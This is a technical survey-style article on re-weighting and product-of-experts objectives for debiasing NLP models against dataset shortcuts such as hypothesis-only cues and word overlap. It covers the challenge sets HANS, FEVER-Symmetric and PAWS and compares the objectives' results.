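# Re-weighting and bias-discounting objectives for debiasing NLP models

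## Dataset shortcuts and the test sets that expose them

The labelled examples used to train natural language processing (NLP) models often contain dataset biases, or shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. "Bias" here refers to the statistics of a dataset, not to prejudice against social groups. Re-weighting and bias-discounting objectives are training losses meant to keep a language model from depending on these features. Most use a second, deliberately limited "bias-only" model to find the training examples that a shortcut alone can solve. Much of the research has used three tasks in which a classifier compares two pieces of text.

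### Three sentence-pair tasks

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". This pair comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,152 pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. SNLI's premises are nearly all photo captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced its successor, MultiNLI (MNLI), which covers ten genres of written and spoken English. The training data includes only five of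 these genres, so MNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from sources unseen in training.

The two texts in fact verification are a claim and a piece of evidence. The standard dataset is FEVER, whose 185,445 claims are labeled supported, refuted or not enough information, according to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018). One FEVER claim is that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life. The evidence, from Wikipedia, places him in a street gang with roots in Los Angeles, and the label is refuted.

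Paraphrase identification is the binary task of deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights to Florida from NYC" are paraphrases, but "Flights from Florida to New York" is not a paraphrase of either. The usual training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora.

### What cross-entropy training rewards

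Classifiers for all three tasks ordinarily learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the correct label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $y_i$ its correct label and $N$ the number of examples, which all count equally. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct label, not on how the model arrives at it. If a model used only a feature $b$ of the input, its lowest attainable expected loss would be the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid b)$, which equals the entropy of the labels minus the mutual information between feature and label. So every feature that carries information about the label in the training data lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with the task.

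In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in FEVER's training claims went with the label refuted. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the three labels has a loss of 1.10 (in natural logarithms) on every example. If it instead assigns 0.83 to refuted whenever a claim contains "did not", and splits the remainder evenly between the other two labels, its average loss on these claims falls to about 0.57, even though it has not used the evidence.

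The shortcut also weakens the training signal for learning anything better. With the usual softmax output, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is $p(y_i \mid x_i) - 1$. On a refuted claim with "did not", its magnitude drops from 0.67 to 0.17 once the model has learned the shortcut, so the examples that the shortcut solves contribute about a quarter of their former signal. The exceptions still produce large gradients in the opposite direction, but there are few of them. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) makes the general point that if a heuristic often gives the correct output, the loss provides little incentive to generalise to harder cases as a person would.

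### Words that give away the label

Two shortcuts recur throughout the literature on debiasing objectives. In one, words in the hypothesis (or in the claim, for FEVER) reveal the label without the other text.

This shortcut comes from how people wrote the data. Bowman and colleagues gave about 2,500 crowd workers photo captions and asked them to write, for each caption, one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traced the habits that workers developed after doing this many times. To get an entailed sentence, they made the premise vaguer, so words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment. For a neutral sentence, they added a plausible detail, often a purpose or a cause. For a contradiction,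 they negated something, as in "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", written for a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks. Length also helps predict the label, since neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be long and entailed ones short. Some of the habits may come from the instructions, whose sample answers for a caption about two dogs included "There are animals outdoors" and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick".

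The standard way to measure these shortcuts is to train a classifier on the hypothesis alone. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) did this with BERT, a pretrained language model that they adapted to the task. It reached 61.8% accuracy on SNLI and 52.5% on MNLI, where always choosing the most frequent label gives 34.2% and 35.4%. Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% on SNLI with fastText, a much simpler classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs. Since a simpler model scored higher, any one of these figures is better read as a lower bound on how much the hypothesis reveals about the label.

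FEVER has the same weakness for a similar reason. Its annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, producing what *FEVER* (2018) calls mutations, and a convenient way to make a true claim false is to negate it. "Yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" predict the refuted label about as strongly as "did not" does. Schuster and colleagues found that BERT reached 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone, against a majority rate of 33.3%. Some of that could come from world knowledge, because some claims are obviously false. To check, they trained an older sentence encoder on the claims twice, once with pretrained word vectors and once with random ones, which carry no outside knowledge. Accuracy was 57.3% with the pretrained vectors and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the success came from phrasing. Evidence still helps a full model. *Elastic weight consolidation for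 better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, scores 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% with evidence.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on NLI data written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one language model's data did much better on another's than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar cues that differ from those in SNLI. Negation remains the clearest cue in more recent work. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model's top features for contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never", and its average confidence was 0.84 for contradiction, 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment.

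### Word overlap read as entailment

The other recurring shortcut is word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. If every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, entailment is usually the right guess. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this guess is right when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but wrong when it is "The actor was paid by the judge".

McCoy and colleagues distinguished three versions of this heuristic, each a special case of the one before. A model using the lexical overlap heuristic predicts entailment whenever all the words in the hypothesis appear in the premise. With the subsequence heuristic, it does so only when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not entail "The actor danced". The constituent heuristic also requires the stretch to be a complete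 grammatical unit of the premise. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept".

Training on MNLI favors all three heuristics. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. The counts were 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can fit them by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first. Word overlap also predicts the label in the paraphrase dataset QQP, where only 20% of the roughly 1,000 pairs whose two questions contain exactly the same words are not paraphrases.

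### Why an ordinary test set misses the problem

Researchers normally test a classifier on held-out data collected in the same way as the training data, and they call the result its in-distribution accuracy. Since the same workers with the same habits wrote the test examples, the shortcut works on them too.

He and colleagues stated the difference formally. They split an input $x$ into a part $g(x)$, whose relation to the label is stable, and biased features $b(x)$. With $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for the test distribution, there is dataset bias when

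$$P(y \mid b(x)) \neq Q(y \mid b(x))$$

The word "not" is less strongly associated with contradiction under $Q$ than under $P$, even though it may be just as common. In-distribution testing cannot detect this change because it sets $Q$ equal to $P$. Out-of-distribution testing uses a different $Q$. A challenge set is a test set built so that one particular shortcut fails.

### How the challenge sets are built

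**The SNLI and MNLI hard sets** are subsets of existing evaluation data. Gururangan and colleagues ran their fastText hypothesis-only classifier on each test set and labelled the examples it got right "easy" and the rest "hard". DIIN, one of the strongest NLI models of the time, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Because MNLI's test labels are not public, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) used the same method to build hard sets from the MNLI development data.

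How a hard test set is selected affects what a score on it means. The fastText classifier used to define a hard set scores zero on it, so a model that relies on similar cues can score below one third, the accuracy of random guessing. A hard set also contains cues of its own. Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing contradictions containing "no" from a dataset would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed examples, making it a new artifact that signals against contradiction. Their warning was about training data, but a hard test set has the same skew, and a model that merely learned to discount "no" as a sign of contradiction could score higher on it.

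**HANS** (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) contains 30,000 synthetic examples. For each of the three overlap heuristics, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which the heuristic is right and five on which it is wrong, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence is plausible, which prevents a model from rejecting a hypothesis because it is odd. They also merged contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment. A model that always follows the heuristics scores 100% on one half of the examples and 0% on the other, or 50% overall. Four models trained on MNLI came close to that pattern, with accuracy under 10% on most of the non-entailment cases. Linguists averaged 97% and crowd workers 76%, which suggests that the sentences are somewhat tricky. However, the crowd workers were almost equally accurate on the two halves,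 so their errors did not follow the heuristics.

In **FEVER-Symmetric**, every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted. Schuster and colleagues started with 239 claim-evidence pairs and, for each, wrote a second pair with the same label but a contrary fact. For example, if the original claim and evidence both state that Tim Roth is an English actor, the new ones state that he is American. Pairing each claim with the other's evidence gives two more pairs with the opposite label, for a total of 956. The set has no "not enough information" label, so a claim-only classifier can do no better than 50%.

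Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built **PAWS** (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) to test whether paraphrase identification models rely on word overlap. They swapped words of the same type within a sentence, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?", and kept only the results that a language model scored as fluent. Because swapping mostly yields non-paraphrases, they added pairs to the Wikipedia part of the dataset by translating sentences into German and back, which mostly preserves the meaning. Five people judged each pair, and only pairs on which at least four agreed were kept. In PAWS-QQP, the part drawn from Quora, 31.3% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" would score about 31%, and one that never does would score about 69%.

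The table lists these floors next to the accuracy of BERT trained with plain cross-entropy. The PAWS row comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the others come from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues.

| Challenge set | Shortcut it tests | Accuracy from the shortcut alone | BERT, ordinary test data | BERT, challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard | Hypothesis words | 0% for the classifier that defined it | 90.5% | 80.5% |
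| MNLI mismatched hard | Hypothesis words | 0% for the classifier that defined it | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| HANS | Word overlap | 50% | 84.5% | 61.9% |
| FEVER-Symmetric | Claim words | 50% | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| PAWS-QQP | Word overlap | about 31% | 90.5% | 33.5% |

The last column does not rank the sets by difficulty, because each set has a different floor. BERT's 80.5% on SNLI hard is far above what fastText's cues would produce, while its 33.5% on PAWS-QQP is almost exactly what a model would score by calling every pair a paraphrase. The low scores do not prove that BERT cannot represent word order, because the original training data did too little to teach it to use word order. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data, BERT's accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose to 85.0% and its accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%.

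Each test set targets one shortcut, so a good score on one isn't evidence that a model avoids the others. He et al. ran two limited classifiers on the lexical overlap part of HANS and measured F1, which combines precision and recall, for the non-entailment label. A classifier built mainly on overlap features scored 0.0, while a hypothesis-only classifier, which can't measure overlap because it never sees the premise, scored 44.4. HANS is therefore useful for detecting reliance on overlap, but largely misses reliance on words in the hypothesis that give away the label.

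### Why deleting the words is no remedy

Removing shortcut words such as "not" from the data would also remove meaning that the task needs. Without "not", "The man is not sleeping" means the opposite, and the correct label may change. "Animal" is a sign of entailment partly because a dog is an animal, and Gururangan and colleagues cautioned that a model deprived of such examples may fail to learn the inference. These examples are correctly labelled. The problem, as He and colleagues argued, is that the feature and the label are far more strongly related in the training data than elsewhere.

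## The first objectives built on a bias-only model, 2019

When a feature correlates too strongly with a label in the training data, one remedy is to reweight the examples without changing their text. Schuster and colleagues did this for FEVER by counting phrases. At about the same time, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He and colleagues used a trained bias-only classifier instead of phrase counts. Such a classifier can capture shortcuts that no list of phrases would cover.

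### Weights from phrase counts

Schuster and colleagues gave each training example $i$ an additional weight $\alpha_i$, which cannot be negative. For each phrase $w_j$ and each label $c$, they computed the weighted share of the claims containing the phrase that carry the label:

$$s_j^c = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[w_j \in x_i]\,(1+\alpha_i)\,\mathbb{1}[y_i = c]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[w_j \in x_i]\,(1+\alpha_i)}$$

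With every $\alpha_i$ at zero, the share for "did not" and refuted is the raw 0.83. The weights are the solution of

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \sum_j \max_c s_j^c + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much large weights count against a solution. With three labels, the largest share for a phrase cannot fall below one third, and it reaches that floor only when the phrase reveals nothing about the label. This calculation happens once, before training. The classifier then minimises $\sum_i (1+\alpha_i)\,L(x_i, y_i)$, where $L$ is its usual loss.

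The extra weights can only increase a claim's total weight, so the method works mainly by giving more weight to exceptions, such as claims that contain "did not" but are not refuted. Of every 100 claims with "did not", 83 are refuted. If those 83 keep a weight of 1, the other 17 need a weight of about 9 each to lower the refuted share to 0.35, its value after optimisation. The refuted share also fell from 0.90 to 0.33 for "yet to" and from 0.87 to 0.35 for "refused to".

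With these weights, BERT's accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, and the accuracy of ESIM, an older recurrent network, rose from 55.9% to 59.3%. On ordinary FEVER data, BERT lost 1.6 points and ESIM lost 4.8. In the paper's code repository, Schuster, Shah and colleagues report averages over five training runs of BERT. On FEVER-Symmetric, BERT averaged 57.5% without the weights and 61.6% with them, and on ordinary data it averaged almost exactly 86% either way. So the gain is repeatable, and BERT's small loss may have been chance. Still, 61.6% is not far above the 50% a model can get from the claim alone, even though the most telling phrases no longer predict the label. This is probably because the method balances each phrase separately, so a classifier can still combine several phrases or use cues that are not phrases.

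### Deletion and Reweight

The methods with a bias-only model have two training stages. The first trains the bias-only model on the shortcut. The second freezes that model and uses its predictions to alter the loss of the main model, which is used alone at test time. Below, $b_k$ and $p_k$ are the probabilities that the bias-only model and the main model, respectively, assign to label $k$, and $y$ is the correct label.

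The choice of bias-only model is where knowledge of the shortcut enters. For HANS, Clark and colleagues used a shallow linear classifier with five features, among them whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise and whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of it. He and colleagues compared three:

- HYPO is the BERT classifier that reads only the hypothesis.
- CBOW reads both sentences but reduces each to the sum of its word vectors, so it has no access to word order.
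- HAND uses hand-chosen features: the words that the two sentences share, the words found only in the hypothesis, the degree of overlap, the presence of "not" or "n't", and the difference in length.

CBOW reached 66.1% on MNLI and HAND 65.4%, both well above HYPO's 52.5%.

The crudest use of such a classifier is to delete every training example that it gets right. He and colleagues called this RM and included it as a baseline:

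$$\mathcal{L}_{RM} = -\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_k b_{i,k} \neq y_i\big]\,\log p_{i,y_i}$$

Deleting the examples that the bias-only model classified correctly badly damaged the main model. With HAND as the bias-only model, BERT's accuracy on MNLI dropped from 84.5% to 51.7%. With CBOW, the accuracy of decomposable attention, a smaller network that compares the words of the two sentences without regard to order, dropped from 72.2% to 26.8%. That is below the one third that random guessing would give, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. The bias-only model is wrong on every remaining example, so the correct label is never the one the shortcut predicts. A main model that learns this rule fails on ordinary data, where the shortcut usually works.

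Reweight keeps every example and discounts it in proportion to the bias-only model's success:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RW} = -\sum_i (1 - b_{i,y_i})\,\log p_{i,y_i}$$

An example keeps a tenth of its loss if the bias-only model gives its correct label a probability of 0.9, and nine tenths if that probability is 0.1. Clark and colleagues used this weighting as their baseline. The debiased focal loss that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues proposed gives the same weighting when $\gamma = 1$.

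How far Reweight weakens a shortcut depends on the number of labels. If the bias-only model's probabilities match the true label frequencies among examples with a given cue, label $k$ has a total weight proportional to $b_k(1-b_k)$ among those examples. With two labels, this product is the same for both, so the cue loses all its predictive value. With three, the products usually differ, and the cue keeps some of it. For example, the bias-only probabilities for "did not" are 0.83 for refuted and 0.085 for each of the other two labels. Reweight lowers the refuted share from 83% to 48%, so the phrase remains a useful cue.

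### Product of experts

A product of experts (PoE) changes the prediction on which the loss is computed, where Reweight changes only the weight of the example. It multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label and rescales them to add up to one:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{b_k\,p_k}{\sum_j b_j\,p_j} = \mathrm{softmax}_k(\log b + \log p)$$

The main model then learns by minimising the negative log of $\hat p_y$:

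$$\mathcal{L}_{PoE} = -\log \hat p_y = -\log p_y - \log b_y + \log \sum_j b_j\,p_j$$

Clark and colleagues called this objective the bias product. He He and colleagues derived the same formula in a different way and called it DRiFt, for "Debias by Residual Fitting". DRiFt adds the two models' scores before the softmax, so the main model has to supply whatever the bias-only model's scores lack. Adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and renormalizing. The middle term of the loss, $-\log b_y$, is constant because the bias-only model is frozen. The other terms are ordinary cross-entropy and $\log\sum_j b_j p_j$, which grows when both models put their probability on the same labels.

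**Derivation from Bayes' rule.** Split the input $x$ into the biased features $x_b$ and everything else, $x_r$, and assume that the two are independent once the label $c$ is known. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(c \mid x_b, x_r) &\propto P(c \mid x_r)\,P(x_b \mid c, x_r) \\
&= P(c \mid x_r)\,P(x_b \mid c) \\
&\propto P(c \mid x_r)\,\frac{P(c \mid x_b)}{P(c)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line applies Bayes' rule with $x_r$ held fixed, the second uses the independence assumption, and the third applies Bayes' rule again to $P(x_b \mid c)$. The bias-only model estimates $P(c \mid x_b)$. If the product fits the training data well, the main model is left to estimate $P(c \mid x_r)$, a prediction from everything except the shortcut. This matters because nobody can produce $x_r$ directly, for example by writing out a sentence pair with its word overlap removed.

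Clark and colleagues dropped the division by $P(c)$. On MNLI the three labels are equally common, so this has no effect. Where the labels are unbalanced, the main model instead learns $P(c \mid x_r)/P(c)$, which also removes the overall frequency of each label. They wanted that effect for visual question answering, one of their tasks.

**Gradient.** Write $s_k$ for the main model's score for label $k$, so that $p = \mathrm{softmax}(s)$. Then $\hat p_k$ is proportional to $b_k e^{s_k}$, and

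$$\log \hat p_y = \log b_y + s_y - \log \sum_j b_j e^{s_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{PoE}}{\partial s_k} = \hat p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

Cross-entropy has the same gradient with $p_k$ in place of $\hat p_k$. Two limits follow:

- If the bias-only model is certain and right, $b_y \to 1$ and hence $\hat p_y \to 1$. Every component of the gradient goes to zero, and the main model learns nothing from the example.
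- If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, $b$ cancels out of the product, so $\hat p = p$ and the update is that of ordinary cross-entropy.

When the bias-only model is certain and wrong, $\hat p_y$ is close to zero and the example produces nearly the largest gradient possible, whatever the main model predicts.

The claims with "did not" show how this removes a shortcut. Suppose the main model still gives each label one third and the bias-only model gives refuted 0.83. On the 83% of these claims that are refuted, the gradient for the refuted score is $0.83 - 1 = -0.17$. On the other 17% it is $+0.83$. The average is $0.83 \times (-0.17) + 0.17 \times 0.83 = 0$, so the phrase alone does not raise or lower the main model's refuted score on average. Under cross-entropy the average would be $0.33 - 0.83 = -0.50$, which would push the score up strongly.

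This balance depends on the bias-only model's confidence being accurate. If that model gave refuted a probability of 0.95 when the true share is 0.83, the average gradient would be $+0.12$, which would train the main model to treat "did not" as a sign against refuted. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (2021) proves more generally that, beyond a threshold, the debiased model gets worse as the bias-only model's calibration error grows. Correcting an over-confident bias-only model can improve accuracy on both ordinary and shifted test data.

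He and colleagues tested the objective on a shortcut of known strength. They put a label word at the start of each SNLI hypothesis, which matched the correct label in a chosen fraction of the training examples and was random in the test set. At a fraction of 90%, models trained with cross-entropy lost about 20 points of accuracy compared with training on unaltered data. With DRiFt the largest loss was about 5 points, even though the bias-only model, HYPO, had no information about which word was planted. However, DRiFt started from a lower accuracy, because HYPO also captures useful information that the main model then doesn't fully learn. If the planted word is right on every training example, the bias-only model becomes perfect, the main model's gradient is zero everywhere, and only different data can help.

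### Learned-Mixin and the entropy penalty

PoE gives the bias-only model the same influence on every example. Clark and colleagues considered the independence assumption behind this too strong for many datasets, since the rest of the input may show when the shortcut is unreliable. Their Learned-Mixin lets the main model set the influence for each input:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\big(1 + e^{\,w \cdot h(x)}\big)$$

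Here $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer and $w$ is a vector learned along with the model's other parameters. The form of $g$ keeps it positive, so the main model can't reverse the bias-only model's predictions. The formula is PoE when $g(x) = 1$ and approaches ordinary cross-entropy as $g(x)$ approaches 0.

That second case is a loophole. Training can absorb the shortcut into $p$ and push $g(x)$ to zero, which leaves a model with no debiasing at all. Learned-Mixin +H closes the loophole with a penalty on entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread:

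$$\mathcal{L}_{+H} = -\log \hat p_y + \lambda\,H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big), \qquad H(z) = -\sum_k z_k \log z_k$$

When $g(x)$ is zero, the distribution inside $H$ is uniform and the penalty is at its maximum. A larger $g(x)$ sharpens the distribution and lowers the penalty, so minimizing the loss favors keeping the bias-only model in the product. The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, must be set by hand.

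### Three artificial cues on MNLI

To compare the objectives under controlled conditions, Clark and colleagues added artificial tokens to MNLI, with "0", "1" and "2" standing for the three labels. The bias-only model received only the first token of the hypothesis, and the main model was a recurrent network similar to ESIM.

- **Indicator:** the first token names the correct label 80% of the time.
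- **Excluder:** the first token names the correct label only 3% of the time, so it nearly always rules out one label.
- **Dependent:** in 80% of examples, the first token names the correct label with 90% probability and a "0" stands at the end of the hypothesis. In the other 20%, the first token is random and a "1" stands at the end. The main model can read the final token, but the bias-only model can't.

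They tested each model on MNLI development data with the first token randomised, and again with the token added as in training. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is an upper bound from training on data with random tokens.

| Cue and test data | Cross-entropy | Reweight | PoE (bias product) | Learned-Mixin | Learned-Mixin +H | Unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, random | 69.36 | 75.44 | 76.27 | 76.29 | 76.77 | 78.94 |
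| Indicator, as in training | 86.49 | 82.74 | 81.32 | 81.35 | 77.65 | 78.94 |
| Excluder, random | 68.06 | 70.36 | 77.33 | 77.80 | 77.90 | 78.94 |
| Excluder, as in training | 83.56 | 83.29 | 80.41 | 78.86 | 78.57 | 78.94 |
| Dependent, random | 63.23 | 69.81 | 71.85 | 75.75 | 75.79 | 78.86 |
| Dependent, as in training | 87.90 | 85.50 | 84.98 | 77.70 | 76.65 | 78.86 |

The gap between a model's two scores for the same cue measures how much the model still relies on the token. On the Indicator cue, the gap is 17 points for cross-entropy, 7 for Reweight, 5 for PoE and less than 1 for Learned-Mixin +H. All the debiasing objectives recover most of the accuracy lost on this cue.

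With Excluder, Reweight gains only 2.3 points over cross-entropy, while PoE gains 9.3. The bias-only model can rule out one label but can't choose between the other two, so it gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example. Reweight therefore gives almost every example a weight of about 0.5, which is nearly the same as not weighting them. The exceptions, where the token names the correct label, get nearly twice that weight, but this raises their share of the total weight only from 3% to between 5% and 6%. PoE avoids this problem because it uses the whole distribution $b$, including the low probability on the excluded label, while Reweight uses only the probability of the correct label.

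Dependent breaks the independence assumption, and PoE scores 3.9 points below Learned-Mixin on it. When the final token is "1", the first token is random, but the bias-only model can't detect this and still favours the label that the first token names. The main model can read the final token, so it learns to offset the bias-only model's error by lowering its own probability for that label. At test time the bias-only model is removed, but the main model still lowers the probability. On these examples, PoE's main model gave the named label an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give it 33%.

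Learned-Mixin gave that label 34.5%. Its $g(x)$ was 0.00 when the first token was random and about 1.9 otherwise, so it had learned to switch off the bias-only model when the cue carried no information. The entropy penalty made almost no difference on this cue, because $g(x)$ did not collapse to zero on all examples.

### Results on HANS

On HANS, the simplest objective did best. Clark and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with each objective and averaged the results over eight runs. They reported accuracy separately for each of the three overlap heuristics. The table averages these across heuristics, with one figure for the examples where the heuristics give the right label (entailment) and one for the examples where they give the wrong label (non-entailment).

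| Objective | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.24 | 98.4 | 26.4 | 62.40 |
| Reweight | 83.54 | 77.8 | 60.6 | 69.19 |
| PoE (bias product) | 82.97 | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.92 |
| Learned-Mixin | 84.29 | 98.1 | 29.9 | 64.00 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 83.97 | 96.1 | 36.2 | 66.15 |

These models differ more than their overall scores suggest. PoE corrected the most errors on non-entailment but lost a third of its accuracy on entailment. Reweight gained less on non-entailment and lost less on entailment, and its overall score was slightly higher. Learned-Mixin +H kept nearly all of its accuracy on entailment and gained about 10 points on non-entailment. Some of the improvement under Reweight and PoE is therefore a general shift toward answering non-entailment. This shift is even clearer with the recurrent network. Under PoE, it gained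 about 29 points on non-entailment and lost about 23 on entailment, so its overall score rose only from 50.58% to 53.69%.

The 1.3-point difference between Reweight and PoE is too small to rank them. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times with ordinary cross-entropy, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but on HANS's non-entailment examples for lexical overlap they ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Those examples are a sixth of HANS, so this variation alone moves the overall score by about 2 points from run to run. Averaging eight runs reduces the noise, but not far below 1.3 points. Clark and colleagues also noticed high variance between runs and suspected that the more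 complex objectives made it worse. The gains of 5 to 7 points over cross-entropy are harder to attribute to chance.

He et al. evaluated DRiFt on HANS with F1 instead of accuracy, so their figures cannot be compared with those above. A model that always answers entailment has an F1 of 66.7 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment. The table shows BERT's F1 for the two labels (entailment / non-entailment) on each part of HANS.

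| Objective and bias-only model | MNLI accuracy | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.5 | 67.2 / 7.8 | 66.7 / 0.4 | 68.1 / 11.9 |
| DRiFt, HYPO | 84.3 | 84.7 / 79.8 | 69.0 / 23.7 | 72.7 / 40.8 |
| DRiFt, CBOW | 82.1 | 80.8 / 75.2 | 68.5 / 29.5 | 71.5 / 40.3 |
| DRiFt, HAND | 81.7 | 77.4 / 70.9 | 71.2 / 41.2 | 75.8 / 61.0 |
| RM, HYPO | 65.5 | 67.2 / 46.0 | 65.2 / 36.6 | 75.5 / 72.2 |
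| RM, CBOW | 54.9 | 5.4 / 66.4 | 8.5 / 64.2 | 34.8 / 65.3 |
| RM, HAND | 51.7 | 10.0 / 66.0 | 4.7 / 66.3 | 9.1 / 67.3 |

Cross-entropy produced a model that nearly always answers entailment, while deletion with HAND produced one that nearly always answers non-entailment, which fits the reversal of the shortcut described above. DRiFt raised the scores for both labels in all nine comparisons. HAND, the only one of the three designed around overlap, gave the best results on the subsequence and constituent parts. HYPO did better on lexical overlap, although it can't measure overlap. Plain BERT varies most between runs on that part of HANS, so the order of the three there may not be stable.

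Weaker main models improved less and lost more accuracy. With HAND as the bias-only model, decomposable attention dropped from 72.2% to 58.8% on MNLI, and its F1 on lexical-overlap non-entailment rose only from 0.5 to 27.1. This network ignores word order, so it has little left to learn from once the bias-only model accounts for the words. More generally, debiasing removes training signal from the examples that the shortcut solves. This appears to hurt BERT less because pretraining has already supplied much of what it needs.

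DRiFt helped BERT much less on the stress tests that He and colleagues also used, which append an irrelevant phrase to MNLI examples. The phrase is either "and false is not true", which adds a negation, or "and true is true", which lowers the rate of word overlap. With the added negation, BERT's F1 for entailment was 2.4 after cross-entropy training and between 4.3 and 17.9 after DRiFt. With "and true is true", it was 19.2 after cross-entropy training, and 27.5, 18.3 and 15.0 after DRiFt with HYPO, CBOW and HAND respectively. The odd phrases may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to any shortcut, and DRiFt cannot correct that confusion. HAND on its own, whose features include overlap and negation, did not collapse on these tests, which suggests that they measure the two shortcuts poorly.

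PoE is still used on the same kind of data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports 89.10% accuracy on SNLI with PoE and 89.30% without it. With PoE, the share of examples on which the main model agrees with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. This drop is larger than it looks, because even a main model that made no errors would agree with the hypothesis-only model on 45.80% of the examples, which is the hypothesis-only model's accuracy.

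### Questions about images and passages

Clark and colleagues also tried the objectives on question answering, with three further challenge sets.

**VQA-CP** contains questions about photos, split so that the typical answer to each type of question differs between the training and test sets. For "What sport..." questions, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in test. The bias-only model sees only which of 65 types the question belongs to.

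**Adversarial SQuAD** tests reading comprehension on passages with an added sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. The bias-only model picks the sentence that shares the most distinctive words with the question.

**TriviaQA-CP**, which they built, omits all questions about people, or all questions about locations, from its training data and tests on questions of the omitted type. The bias-only model takes as input only which words in the passage name a person, a place or another entity.

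The scores below are accuracy for VQA-CP, F1 for Adversarial SQuAD and the percentage of exact matches for TriviaQA-CP.

| Objective | VQA-CP | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA-CP, locations | TriviaQA-CP, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.18 | 42.54 | 41.23 | 39.69 |
| Reweight | 40.06 | 41.55 | 40.14 | 39.96 |
| PoE (bias product) | 39.93 | 47.17 | 44.42 | 40.58 |
| Learned-Mixin | 48.69 | 42.25 | 41.15 | 41.31 |
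| Learned-Mixin +H | 52.05 | 51.84 | 47.77 | 44.37 |

Reweight, the best objective on HANS with BERT, has almost no effect here and makes two of the four scores slightly worse. In the reading tasks, a model must choose among all the words of a passage. A bias-only model that spreads its probability over a whole sentence rarely gives much to the correct word, so the weights $1 - b_y$ are presumably all close to 1, which is another form of the Excluder problem.

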